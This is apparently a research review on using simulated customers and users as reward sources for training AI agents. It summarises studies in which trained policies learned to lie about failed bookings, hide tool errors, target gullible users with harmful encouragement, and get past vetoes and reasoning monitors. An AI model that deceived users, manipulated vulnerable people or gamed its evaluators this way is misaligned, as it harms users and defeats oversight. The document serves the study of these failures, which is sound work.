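A declared purchase is a sound reward only if simulated customers refuse when real ones would. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested this with 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents acting for their adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment.

Chen took a sample of the conversations and paused each one 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's turns. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and the customer's profile, and wrote the customer's next message. A model given another prompt then labelled both the real and the simulated message as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The simulated label minus the real one measures how far the simulated customer overstates interest.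 Because both messages follow the same conversation, any labelling error that depends only on that conversation cancels out.

When Claude played the customer in 374 conversations, it overstated interest by 0.40 for people who never bought and by 0.09 for people who did. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages and 13.5% of simulated ones showed resistance, while 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones were labelled "considering". One real parent wrote "Busy", and the simulated parent asked "How much?" at the same point. The gap in overstatement between non-buyers and buyers was 0.30 with Claude, 0.33 when a DeepSeek model played the customer, and 0.35 when a DeepSeek model did the labelling.

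Chen also told the simulated customer that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. This nearly eliminated the average error but left a difference of 0.29 between the groups, because the simulated customer now resisted too much when it stood in for an eventual buyer. The instruction made it less cooperative but no better at distinguishing customers who would leave from those who would buy. Chen suggests training simulated customers on real conversations in which people lose interest, or adding a separate model of willingness that controls how cooperative they are.

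The errors also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones were considering the purchase. After a push to close the sale, 18.9% of real customers and 10.7% of simulated ones resisted. Chen argues that a policy trained with such simulated customers would learn to pitch and push, because those tactics would rarely meet the refusals they provoke in real people.

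The evidence is stronger for pitching than for pushing, because resistance was also 8.2 points lower among simulated customers than real ones after a neutral question, the same gap as after a push. The gap after a neutral question was based on only 85 cases and was not statistically significant. Chen trained no agent and measured only the next message, so the effect on training is an inference. Simulated and real non-buyers were equally likely to be deciding to buy (4.3%).

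A reward for declared purchases could still favour pressure, because a policy can keep pushing a simulated customer who never leaves. Suppose each push has a 10% chance of success and the policy can push up to five times. If the simulated customer never leaves, the policy makes a sale in 41% of conversations. If real customers leave after 30% of failed pushes, it makes a sale in only 24%. Training would therefore favour pushing over a gentler approach that sells to 30% of both kinds of customer, even though the gentler approach would sell to more real customers.

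Some models are less willing to buy than real customers. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with 3,866 real customer-service sessions, in which 51.24% of customers left their contact details. When general-purpose language models played the customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, so the same sales policy could look hopeless or excellent depending on the model chosen. The study used this rate as a test measure, as *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark of sales agents, did with purchase intention estimated by a classifier.

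### Rewards for each turn and for the sale

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) makes conversion, meaning a successful sale, part of the training reward for an industrial sales agent. A separate language model, rather than the simulated customer, reads the conversation and judges whether the customer intended to buy, scoring it 1 or 0. The simulated customer's replies still influence this judgment. An audit then deducts points for prohibited terms and false promises. *IB-RL* (2026), which covers telephone car sales, also uses a separate model to judge its sales rewards.

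Fixed rules supplied a second reward after each turn. A reply earned up to 1 point for being close to 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It got −2 instead if it both repeated too much earlier wording and closely copied the standard sales script. This penalty was meant to stop the policy from earning the length reward with repetitive stock replies.

Yang and colleagues put turn and session rewards on a common scale before adding them. Suppose the turn advantages have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the session advantages have one of 2. If training adds them and then divides by their combined standard deviation of about 2.01, a turn advantage of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.1 and hardly affects the policy. If training divides each kind by its own standard deviation before adding them, the same turn advantage counts as 1.

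| Training | Conversion | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.23% | 59.11 | 35.87% |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 15.29% |
| Full method | 24.44% | 66.72 | 2.71% |
| Full method without separate scaling | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.68% |
| Full method with single-turn training | 21.64% | 60.09 | 41.75% |

Scaling the turn and session rewards separately made little difference to conversion, and repetition was slightly lower without it. Yang and colleagues justify the method by saying that large session rewards outweigh the turn rewards, but they blame the problems in their comparison runs on turn rewards dominating. The repetition figures fit the second explanation better, since the version without separate scaling followed the turn rules at least as well and sold slightly less.

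The policy trained on single turns learned the clearest shortcut. It gave safe, repetitive replies, so its compliance score rose faster than the others' early in training, but it ended with the fewest sales and the most repetition. None of the ablations changed who judged the sale, so they cannot show whether the policy learned to exploit the judge or the simulated customer.

Conversion was also the main test measure, and a language model again judged it in simulated conversations. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real conversion rates across 50 combinations of product and customer type, which shows that the simulation can predict which products sell well. But the policy learns from how simulated customers respond to changes in sales tactics, and the correlation does not show that real customers would respond the same way.

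## Why taking conversation and reward from one source invites reward hacking

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a policy raising its score through a shortcut that its designers did not intend. Using one simulated user for both conversation and reward invites this for three reasons. First, the policy's words change the beliefs and mood of the simulated user that scores it. Second, the simulated user sees the conversation but not the tool calls or the later consequences. Third, if the model playing the user is too easily pleased, the same error makes the conversation go well and raises the score. Changing the source of reward can remove one of these causes and leave the others in place.

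### A booking tool that sometimes fails

Suppose a policy books flights with a tool that succeeds 70% of the time, and the simulated user can't see the tool's output. The user rates a successful booking 0.9 and an admitted failure 0.3. If the policy falsely claims success, the user reads the same confirmation as after a real booking and also gives 0.9. An honest policy averages a reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, while a policy that always claims success averages 0.90.

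Suppose the tool fails in all four rollouts of a group. The model admits the failure in three and lies in one, so the ratings are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the lie gets a GRPO advantage of about +1.73 and each honest report gets about −0.58.

A policy that lies also gains no reward from doing the job better. An honest policy that retries failed calls and raises its success rate to 80% earns 0.78 instead of 0.72, while a policy that always claims success earns 0.90 whether or not the tool works. This example is invented, but in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a booking agent trained on simulated approval learned to lie about failed bookings.

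Other sources of reward change the comparison:

| Source of reward | Success | Admitted failure | False claim | Honest policy's average | Lying policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Separate judge, transcript only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Database check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Separate judge with the tool log | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

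A separate judge that reads only the transcript makes the same mistake as the simulated user. The database check stops rewarding the lie but doesn't penalize it. When all four bookings fail, every rollout scores 0, so training gives a policy that already lies no signal to stop. The judge that reads the tool log scores the same group 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the lie gets an advantage of −1.73 and each honest report gets +0.58.

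### Influence

When does an agent have a reason to interfere with its own reward? According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, it must be able to cause some event, and that event must in turn raise its reward. In a diagram of causes and effects, the event has to lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to the reward. In a coupled design, the simulated user's state of mind lies on such a path:

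policy's reply → simulated user's beliefs and mood → rating

With a database check, the path to the reward runs through the tool calls and the database, so improving the user's mood doesn't affect the score unless it changes what the user asks for. These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, since a rating might in practice be unaffected by the user's mood. RLVER's rating is a running score of that mood, so it is necessarily affected.

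Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, in which the agent changes the reward process, from gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the process without changing it. Flattering a simulated user fits either description, and the policy has the same incentive to do it under both. Training freezes the user's weights, so the policy can only exploit the function that turns a conversation into a rating. But if the reward process is the character, with its current standards and mood, flattery changes it. Everitt and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which part of the environment one treats as the reward function. For example, they count it as tampering when social-media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to get more likes, if the algorithms' task is to serve useful content.

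*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that is trained to maximise its user's reported satisfaction and might learn to make the user easier to satisfy. As a remedy, the paper proposes separating the action the agent takes from the action that is scored. If this method were applied to a conversation, the policy would write two replies independently, a and k. The user would receive a but rate k, and training would change only the probability of k.

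If d(k) is the user's uninfluenced opinion of reply k, and c(a) is the amount by which reply a has lifted the user's mood and hence its ratings, then ordinary training rewards reply a with d(a) + c(a), which reinforces flattery. Decoupled approval rewards reply k with d(k) + c(a). Because the policy drew the two replies independently, a flattering a is no more likely to accompany one k than another, so c(a) averages out. GRPO's group average does not remove c(a), because each rollout has its own copy of the simulated user and a flattering reply raises only its own rollout's rating.

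The proof assumes that the user's improved mood raises all ratings by the same amount. But a reply that persuades a customer that hidden fees are normal would raise the ratings of some later replies more than others. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the user knows enough to judge an action's consequences. In the booking example, k might be a false confirmation, and the user would still rate it 0.9. In their experiments, ordinary agents tampered and decoupled ones did not, but the setting was a simulated 3D world with no conversation.

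### Missing information

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of what the policy did. In its main example, the policy installs software and can keep error messages out of the log the evaluator reads. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, training favours hiding the messages.

Let G be the true value of a rollout and G_obs the value that the evaluator assigns on the available evidence. Overestimation, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and underestimation, E⁻, is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over a policy's rollouts,

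G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

If the policy that looks best to the evaluator differs from the policy that really is best, it has a higher G_obs and a lower G, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation deceptive inflation and the reduced underestimation overjustification. In overjustification, the policy lowers G to prove that it did the work, for instance by filling the log with details that the user would prefer not to see.

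The lying booking policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation. If a false confirmation is worth 0 and the other ratings are accurate, the lying policy's average overestimation is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, compared with zero for the honest policy, and its average rating is higher. The formal analysis excludes agents that report on their own results, because it assumes the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the environment. In a conversation about a booking, however, the policy's report is nearly all the evidence the user has.

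Making the simulated user more suspicious does not solve this. True and false confirmations read the same, so they must get the same average rating. Lying about a failed booking stops raising the reward only if that rating falls to 0.3 or below, and then a real booking earns no more than an admitted failure.

The policy also loses nothing by deceiving the user. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with its reward function has some incentive to keep them accurate, because it relies on them too. The booking policy reads the tool's output directly, so it still has accurate information when it misleads the user.

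*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how this limit affects a separate judge. Mohammadi inserted six types of fault into correct customer-support runs. Four of the types, including a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply could not detect these four types. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs.

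A judge with access to the log may still fail to compare the reply with it. The judge that saw every step caught only 18% of invented promises in replies. Suppose the judge in the booking example caught 18% of lies and gave the rest 0.9. A lie about a failed booking would then earn 0.74 on average, compared with 0.5 for admitting the failure. Honesty would earn more only if the judge caught more than 44% of lies. A false booking confirmation may be easier to catch than an invented promise, since the log contradicts it. If the supplied record lacks the evidence, the judge has to fetch it, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends judges that can query the database or repeat a critical step before giving a verdict.

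Some of the missing information does not exist when the conversation ends. A customer who buys a television on the policy's advice finds out later whether it has the promised resolution. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to simulate the purchase and its outcome before the simulated customer gives feedback.

### Shared error

An easily pleased simulated user helps the policy twice, first by accepting a vague answer that a person would have questioned, and then by rating the resulting smooth conversation highly. Chen notes that simulated users inherit this agreeableness from the models that play them.

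*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench's tasks and found the simulated users too agreeable, both in conversation and when rating the agent. In conversation, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, against 15.3% of people's, and simulated users were more likely to try another approach than to blame the agent. GPT-5.1 also filled in the questionnaire about the agent for the same conversations that people had rated. On scales with three to five options, its average rating was 1.11 points higher than theirs for how human the agent seemed and 0.83 higher for willingness to use it again. This leniency was limited to the experience, as GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

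When one model writes the simulated user's messages and also gives the rating, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Suppose the model fails to notice a bad reply 40% of the time. If its next message and its rating both depend on the same reading of that reply, both will be favourable for 40% of bad replies. If a second model with the same failure rate but independent errors gave the rating, both would be favourable for only 16%.

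Real models' errors are only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves. Judges also overestimated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same provider. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave models of their own family too much credit even with written scoring criteria, though two Llama judges showed the opposite tendency on medical questions. A judge from a different family than both the policy and the simulated user should therefore help, but it will still share some of their mistakes.

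Whether a simulated user is too agreeable also depends on the model. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had language models write the next user message in recorded conversations between people and ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less often than the real users, by 5 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back more often, by 12.8 and 26.1 points respectively.

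Luna also pushed back for different reasons than real users did. Real users objected to 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it, whereas Luna objected to 27.1% of each. Its objections depended mainly on whether the assistant's position was wrong, as judged by another GPT model. Huang did not collect ratings, but a simulated user that argues from its own beliefs, rather than those of the person it is playing, would probably rate replies from them too. A policy could then earn high scores by agreeing with the simulated user's mistaken beliefs, even though it pushes back often.

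### Which causes each source removes

The table includes the two ways of changing how the simulated user gives its rating, as well as the sources that replace it.

| Source of reward | Influence | Missing information | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user's rating | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Simulated user's rating of a separately drawn reply | Removed if the policy's words shift all ratings equally | Remains | Remains |
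| Simulated user's rating after the outcome | Reduced | Removed for the outcomes shown | Remains |
| Separate judge, transcript only | Reduced, though the policy's words can still persuade the judge | Remains | Reduced if the two models make different errors |
| Separate judge with the tool log | Reduced, as above | Removed for tool calls if the judge checks them, but not for later consequences | Reduced, as above |
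| Ground-truth check | Removed for the facts checked | Removed for the facts checked | Removed from the score |

None of these changes makes the simulated user's messages more realistic, so the policy may still get little practice with demanding people.

### Is every reward open to the same objection?

Williams and colleagues write that any form of feedback will be somewhat imperfect and open to gaming. If so, the argument against taking conversation and reward from one source may seem to count against every other source of feedback too.

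The reply overlooks the difference between random errors and errors the policy can influence. Suppose the database check in the booking example gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. Both policies then earn 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Lying still gains nothing, because the policy's words don't affect when the check fails. Liang and colleagues rely on the same principle. Their simulated outcomes may be wrong, but if the model that produces them is not shown the policy's advice, the policy cannot make them look better by exaggerating.

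Separating the reward from the simulated user would not prevent reward hacking. A policy could still exploit a consistent mistake in a database check or win over a judge with persuasive writing. Taking conversation and reward from one source adds ways to raise the reward without doing the task better, but training will not necessarily find them, and how often it does has to be measured by experiment. Naous and colleagues tested their assistants against checklists of 10 to 12 requirements per task, which the simulated user's satisfaction could not affect, and the assistants trained with their simulated user had the highest average scores.

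### The user's own view as part of the outcome

A harder objection is that the user's opinion is part of what the reward should measure. In the τ-bench study with human users, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can't distinguish a correct refusal from a partial success. People also rated the agent's efficiency and manner almost the same whether the conversation passed or failed, so training a policy only on the check would not reward it for improving either.

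This is a good argument for asking the user, but the user's answer depends on what they know at the time. Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with one of two assistants. One had learned from feedback that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation, and the other from feedback they gave after the simulated purchase. At the end of the conversation, people rated the assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first assistant's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. People regretted their decision in 64% of cases with the first and 23% with the second. Both sets of ratings were the users' own, but only the later ones reflected how good the advice was.

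Emotional support is harder because the conversation is meant to change the user's mood. No design could remove the policy's influence on the user without also removing what the reward is supposed to measure. Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of the conditions under which designers expect the reward to match the intended task. For emotional support, those conditions would have to distinguish comfort from false reassurance, though both may produce the same score at the end of a conversation. The developer also wants to know how a person would feel, and the simulated user's score is only an estimate of that.

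## Deception and manipulation learned from simulated approval

A simulated user's weaknesses matter only if a model learns to exploit them during training. Williams and colleagues, whose booking agent learned to lie about failed bookings, tested whether this happens in four kinds of conversation. They posted the study in November 2024 as *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* and presented it at ICLR in 2025 under a slightly different title.

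The simulated approval represented the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot users give. Companies get these ratings for free, whereas they have to pay annotators, and they already have an interest in satisfying users. The experiment tested what a model would learn if a company repeatedly trained it on those ratings.

### From ratings to thumbs up and down

The main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with prior safety training. Williams and colleagues also trained three sizes of Google's Gemma-2. In most environments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user. It wrote any later user messages under one prompt and rated the policy's replies under another, so the design was coupled. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies in the advice conversations because Llama was not realistic enough there.

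Each round of training starts with 160 conversations per environment, each with a different opening. After every reply, the feedback model rates the reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. A program averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, so equal odds on 8 and 9 count as 8.5. It then ranks the 160 conversations, labels the top ten thumbs up and the bottom ten thumbs down, and discards the rest. Williams and colleagues chose this indirect method because models did badly when told to give thumbs up or down only rarely. The policy trains on the labelled replies, and the next round uses the updated policy. Training stops when the reward levels off.

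The training method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. Many other methods need two replies to the same message and a choice between them, which thumbs do not provide. Let s be the logarithm of how many times more probable a reply has become than it was under a frozen copy of the policy. Apart from a weight for each kind of example, KTO tries to increase

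σ(β(s − z)) for a thumbs-up reply

σ(β(z − s)) for a thumbs-down reply

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. z is the policy's average drift from the frozen copy, and β, set to 0.1, controls how soon the curve flattens. If z is 0, the value of a thumbs-up reply is 0.5 when s is 0, 0.73 when s is 10 and 0.95 when s is 30. The curve flattens as s grows, so an example matters less once the policy has learned it.

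Unlike GRPO, this loop does not compare conversations that began the same way, so a reply can earn a thumbs up partly because its user was easy to please. But the choice of algorithm does not seem to explain the results, because Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a form of expert iteration, which trains only on the best conversations. Learning was slower and less reliable with that method.

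### Four kinds of conversation

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for the four environments, enough that no training run used the same one twice.

| Environment | Policy turns | What earns a high rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage the harm, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | 2 | A reply that mentions no error | To lie about the booking, discourage it or ignore the failure |
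| Advice on actions | 2 | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To play down the danger so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, Dorra, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, is thinking about taking medication from work to sell. The trained policy calls the plan clever and advises her to keep an eye on the inventory so no one notices. In another, a chef who has survived an overdose asks about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the policy tells him it is a great idea.

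In the booking environment, the tool always fails. According to the feedback prompt, the user doesn't like errors. The policy is told not to give ticket details without a successful tool call, but it is also told that the user will not know about an error unless the policy mentions it. After training, the policy told a couple celebrating their anniversary that it had reserved a table, although the restaurant's system had just returned an error. In other conversations, it questioned whether the user should make the booking at all, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried.

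The environment for advice on actions can reward the policy for influencing what the user does outside the conversation. For example, a transplant patient is unsure whether to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. After the policy's first reply, another model estimates how likely the patient is to skip it, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. A patient who skips the dose reports feeling wonderful, which tends to raise the rating of the next reply. The trained policy told the patient to trust their gut and said that one missed dose would hardly matter.

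The wording of each political question implies that the user has liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views. When a user asked whether change sometimes requires violence, the trained policy praised Stalin.

Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved well except in some conversations about advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the worst therapy topics, the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful reached 100% for users who rewarded such replies. The speed surprised Williams and colleagues because the training loop finds harmful replies only by random sampling, and a safety-trained model rarely produces them. Small differences among acceptable replies, such as slightly more sympathy for the urge to gamble, were apparently enough to start the drift towards harmful ones.

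The behaviour also carried over between environments. A policy trained only on advice about actions went on to lie consistently about bookings.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Users may all be unable to see a failed tool call, but it is implausible that all users in therapy want encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users reward harmful validation. For conversations about overspending, the researchers told the feedback model that gameable users would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and that the other users would like it to tell them not to.

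The policy receives a short profile of each user, like the notes a commercial chatbot keeps in its memory. The profiles of gameable users include traits such as believing the chatbot's advice is infallible, while the other profiles suggest independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

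Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The profiles and messages are identical except for two character traits. The policy praises the independent Mateo for admitting the harm and offers to explore the causes of his anger. It tells the gullible Mateo that his staff and family are weak and that he should yell at them more often.

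Harmful encouragement can raise the average reward even if only a small minority of users respond well to it. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings from 3 to 9 but lowers everyone else's from 9 to 3. A policy that treats everyone well averages 8.88, one that encourages everyone averages 3.12, and one that encourages only the gameable users averages 9. The gain over treating everyone well is only 0.12 points, but nothing in the reward offsets it, and a developer watching the average would barely notice it.

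The policy could learn whom to target from a trait that did not itself suggest vulnerability. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, Williams and colleagues replaced the gullible and independent traits with hints about a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with a user described as gullible, which would slow the discovery of harmful replies.

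When the opening messages gave no clue to the user's type and the policy had to rely on the user's second message, it often misjudged the user. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users, so hiding the user's type spread some of the harmful behavior to people who did not want it.

### What standard tests miss

Williams and colleagues ran the trained policies through three public tests, in which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests or rejects an answer. The second measures whether a model's comments on a poem, argument or solution become more positive when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third gives a model the start of a sentence 25 times and records whether any of the completions is toxic.

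| Policy | Swayed on answers | Swayed in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

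When every therapy user is gameable, two of the three test scores worsen, rising by about half, which a developer comparing versions might notice. But the policy that lies about bookings scores exactly the same as the original model, and the policy that harms 2% of therapy users scores slightly better. This second policy's harmful behaviour depends on a cue in the user's profile that the test questions do not contain.

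A developer could instead have a language model check the replies in the training conversations. Williams and colleagues found that this catches overt harm, as in therapy talk and political questions, but often misses the subtler steering in the other two environments. An outside evaluator would need access to the training conversations to run this check.

The policy's reasoning did not reliably reveal harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues asked trained policies to write private reasoning before replying, which the policies had not done during training. The reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the policy advised against taking methamphetamine in only one of 20 attempts, even though the user's profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from it. In a few conversations the reasoning openly mentioned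 exploiting the user's dependence, but a monitor that checked only for such statements would miss most of the harm.

### Safety data and a veto

Williams and colleagues found that continuing safety training while the policy learned from users did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when examples from two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, made up 75% of the training data. The safety data did improve the test scores, as the table shows. The therapy policy trained with it scored better than the original model on all three tests while still encouraging harm, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

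The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones, removing them before the policy trained on them. Williams and colleagues tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a veto above 2. In a fourth version, vetoed conversations were used as thumbs-down examples instead of being removed. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

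In the booking environment, the veto stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one example, a user wants a weekend pass to a film festival but wonders whether reading subtitles will be tiring, and the ticket search fails. The original model mentions a technical issue and offers to try again. The policy trained without a veto invents a price and available dates. The policy trained with the veto doesn't mention the error, agrees that subtitles can be tiring, and suggests trying a shorter film before committing to a whole weekend.

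This happened even though the veto model had access to the tool calls and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues had expected the veto to fail only if they hid the tool calls from it. Access to the tool log did help against lies, as the abstract booking example would suggest, but the simulated user's ratings still determined which of the remaining replies the policy learned from. If the user rates a false confirmation 9, a friendly discouragement 6 and an admitted error 2, vetoing the false confirmation makes training favour the discouragement, because the veto does not raise the rating of the admitted error.

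In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. If a developer detects and removes one form of manipulation while the incentive remains, another appears, and each may be harder to detect than the last. An audience member asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that training could exclude them. Carroll thought the policy's reasoning might help, since the trait that makes a user gameable sometimes appears in it. Removing those users would not help with bookings, however, because every user in that setting lacks the same information.

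In therapy talk and political questions, the veto failed in a different way. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. The simulated users probably kept giving a thumbs up to the more indulgent of the permitted replies. This would make the policy more indulgent in general, and nothing in training would stop it from producing replies that the veto would remove. If so, a developer can remove every harmful example and still end up with a harmful policy.

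The reported benefits of the veto may also be somewhat overstated. GPT-4o-mini both applied the veto and, with different prompts, measured most of the harm in the results. A policy that learned to get past the veto during training could therefore also get a better score from the same model afterwards. The results for advice on actions avoid this problem because harm is measured there by how often the user takes the harmful action.

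### How much the simulation proves

The conversations are very short. The policy writes one reply in therapy talk and political questions, and two in the other environments. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm over one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve, but the experiment gives no evidence that a longer conversation with a simulated user makes the problem worse.

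The researchers also built the flaws into the feedback. They instructed gameable users to want harmful validation, made the booking tool fail every time and made risky actions turn out pleasantly. The results therefore cannot show how often a simulated user with ordinary instructions would reward harm. Because every booking failed, an honest policy could not earn the ratings that a successful booking would bring, and training never tested whether the policy would still confirm real bookings accurately.

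Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. Their result with 2% gameable users supports them, because it shows that a small minority of users who reward harmful replies is enough. The same training loop produced appropriate replies for the other 98%, who wanted to hear hard truths, so the harm came from what the feedback rewarded. The experiment's strongest finding is that earlier safety training did not hold when a simulated user's approval rewarded the opposite, at least in models of 2 to 27 billion parameters from 2024.

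### Approval from real users

Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions, which suggests that the problem is not an artefact of simulation. Williams and colleagues cite this result but did not train on real users' approval themselves, because repeatedly deploying such models would have been costly and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

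Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, though a handful of cases cannot establish that the training was the cause.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of the company chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They then trained 70-billion-parameter versions of the chatbot on a weighted combination of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. They compared the versions in live use, with at least a million user prompts for each.

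| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned this association, so the policy learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

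The farewells probably account for little of the 28% increase. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some of that increase may have come from conversations people enjoyed more. But the helpfulness score fell as hearts rose, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

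They had good reasons to trust the signal. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But this evidence, like the questionnaire results for RLVER's emotion scores, came from models that had not been trained to raise the score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

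An unwanted goodbye is trivial compared with advice to take heroin. Meta's policy also had to satisfy helpfulness and safety rewards, and its reward model had learned from a broad population of users who had not been instructed to want harm. The comparison therefore supports the general mechanism, that a policy can raise approval without serving the user better, but not the severity that Williams and colleagues found. It also doesn't show whether the policy targeted particular users. Han and colleagues report averages over all users and broad types of use, which would hardly change if the policy behaved badly with a small minority.

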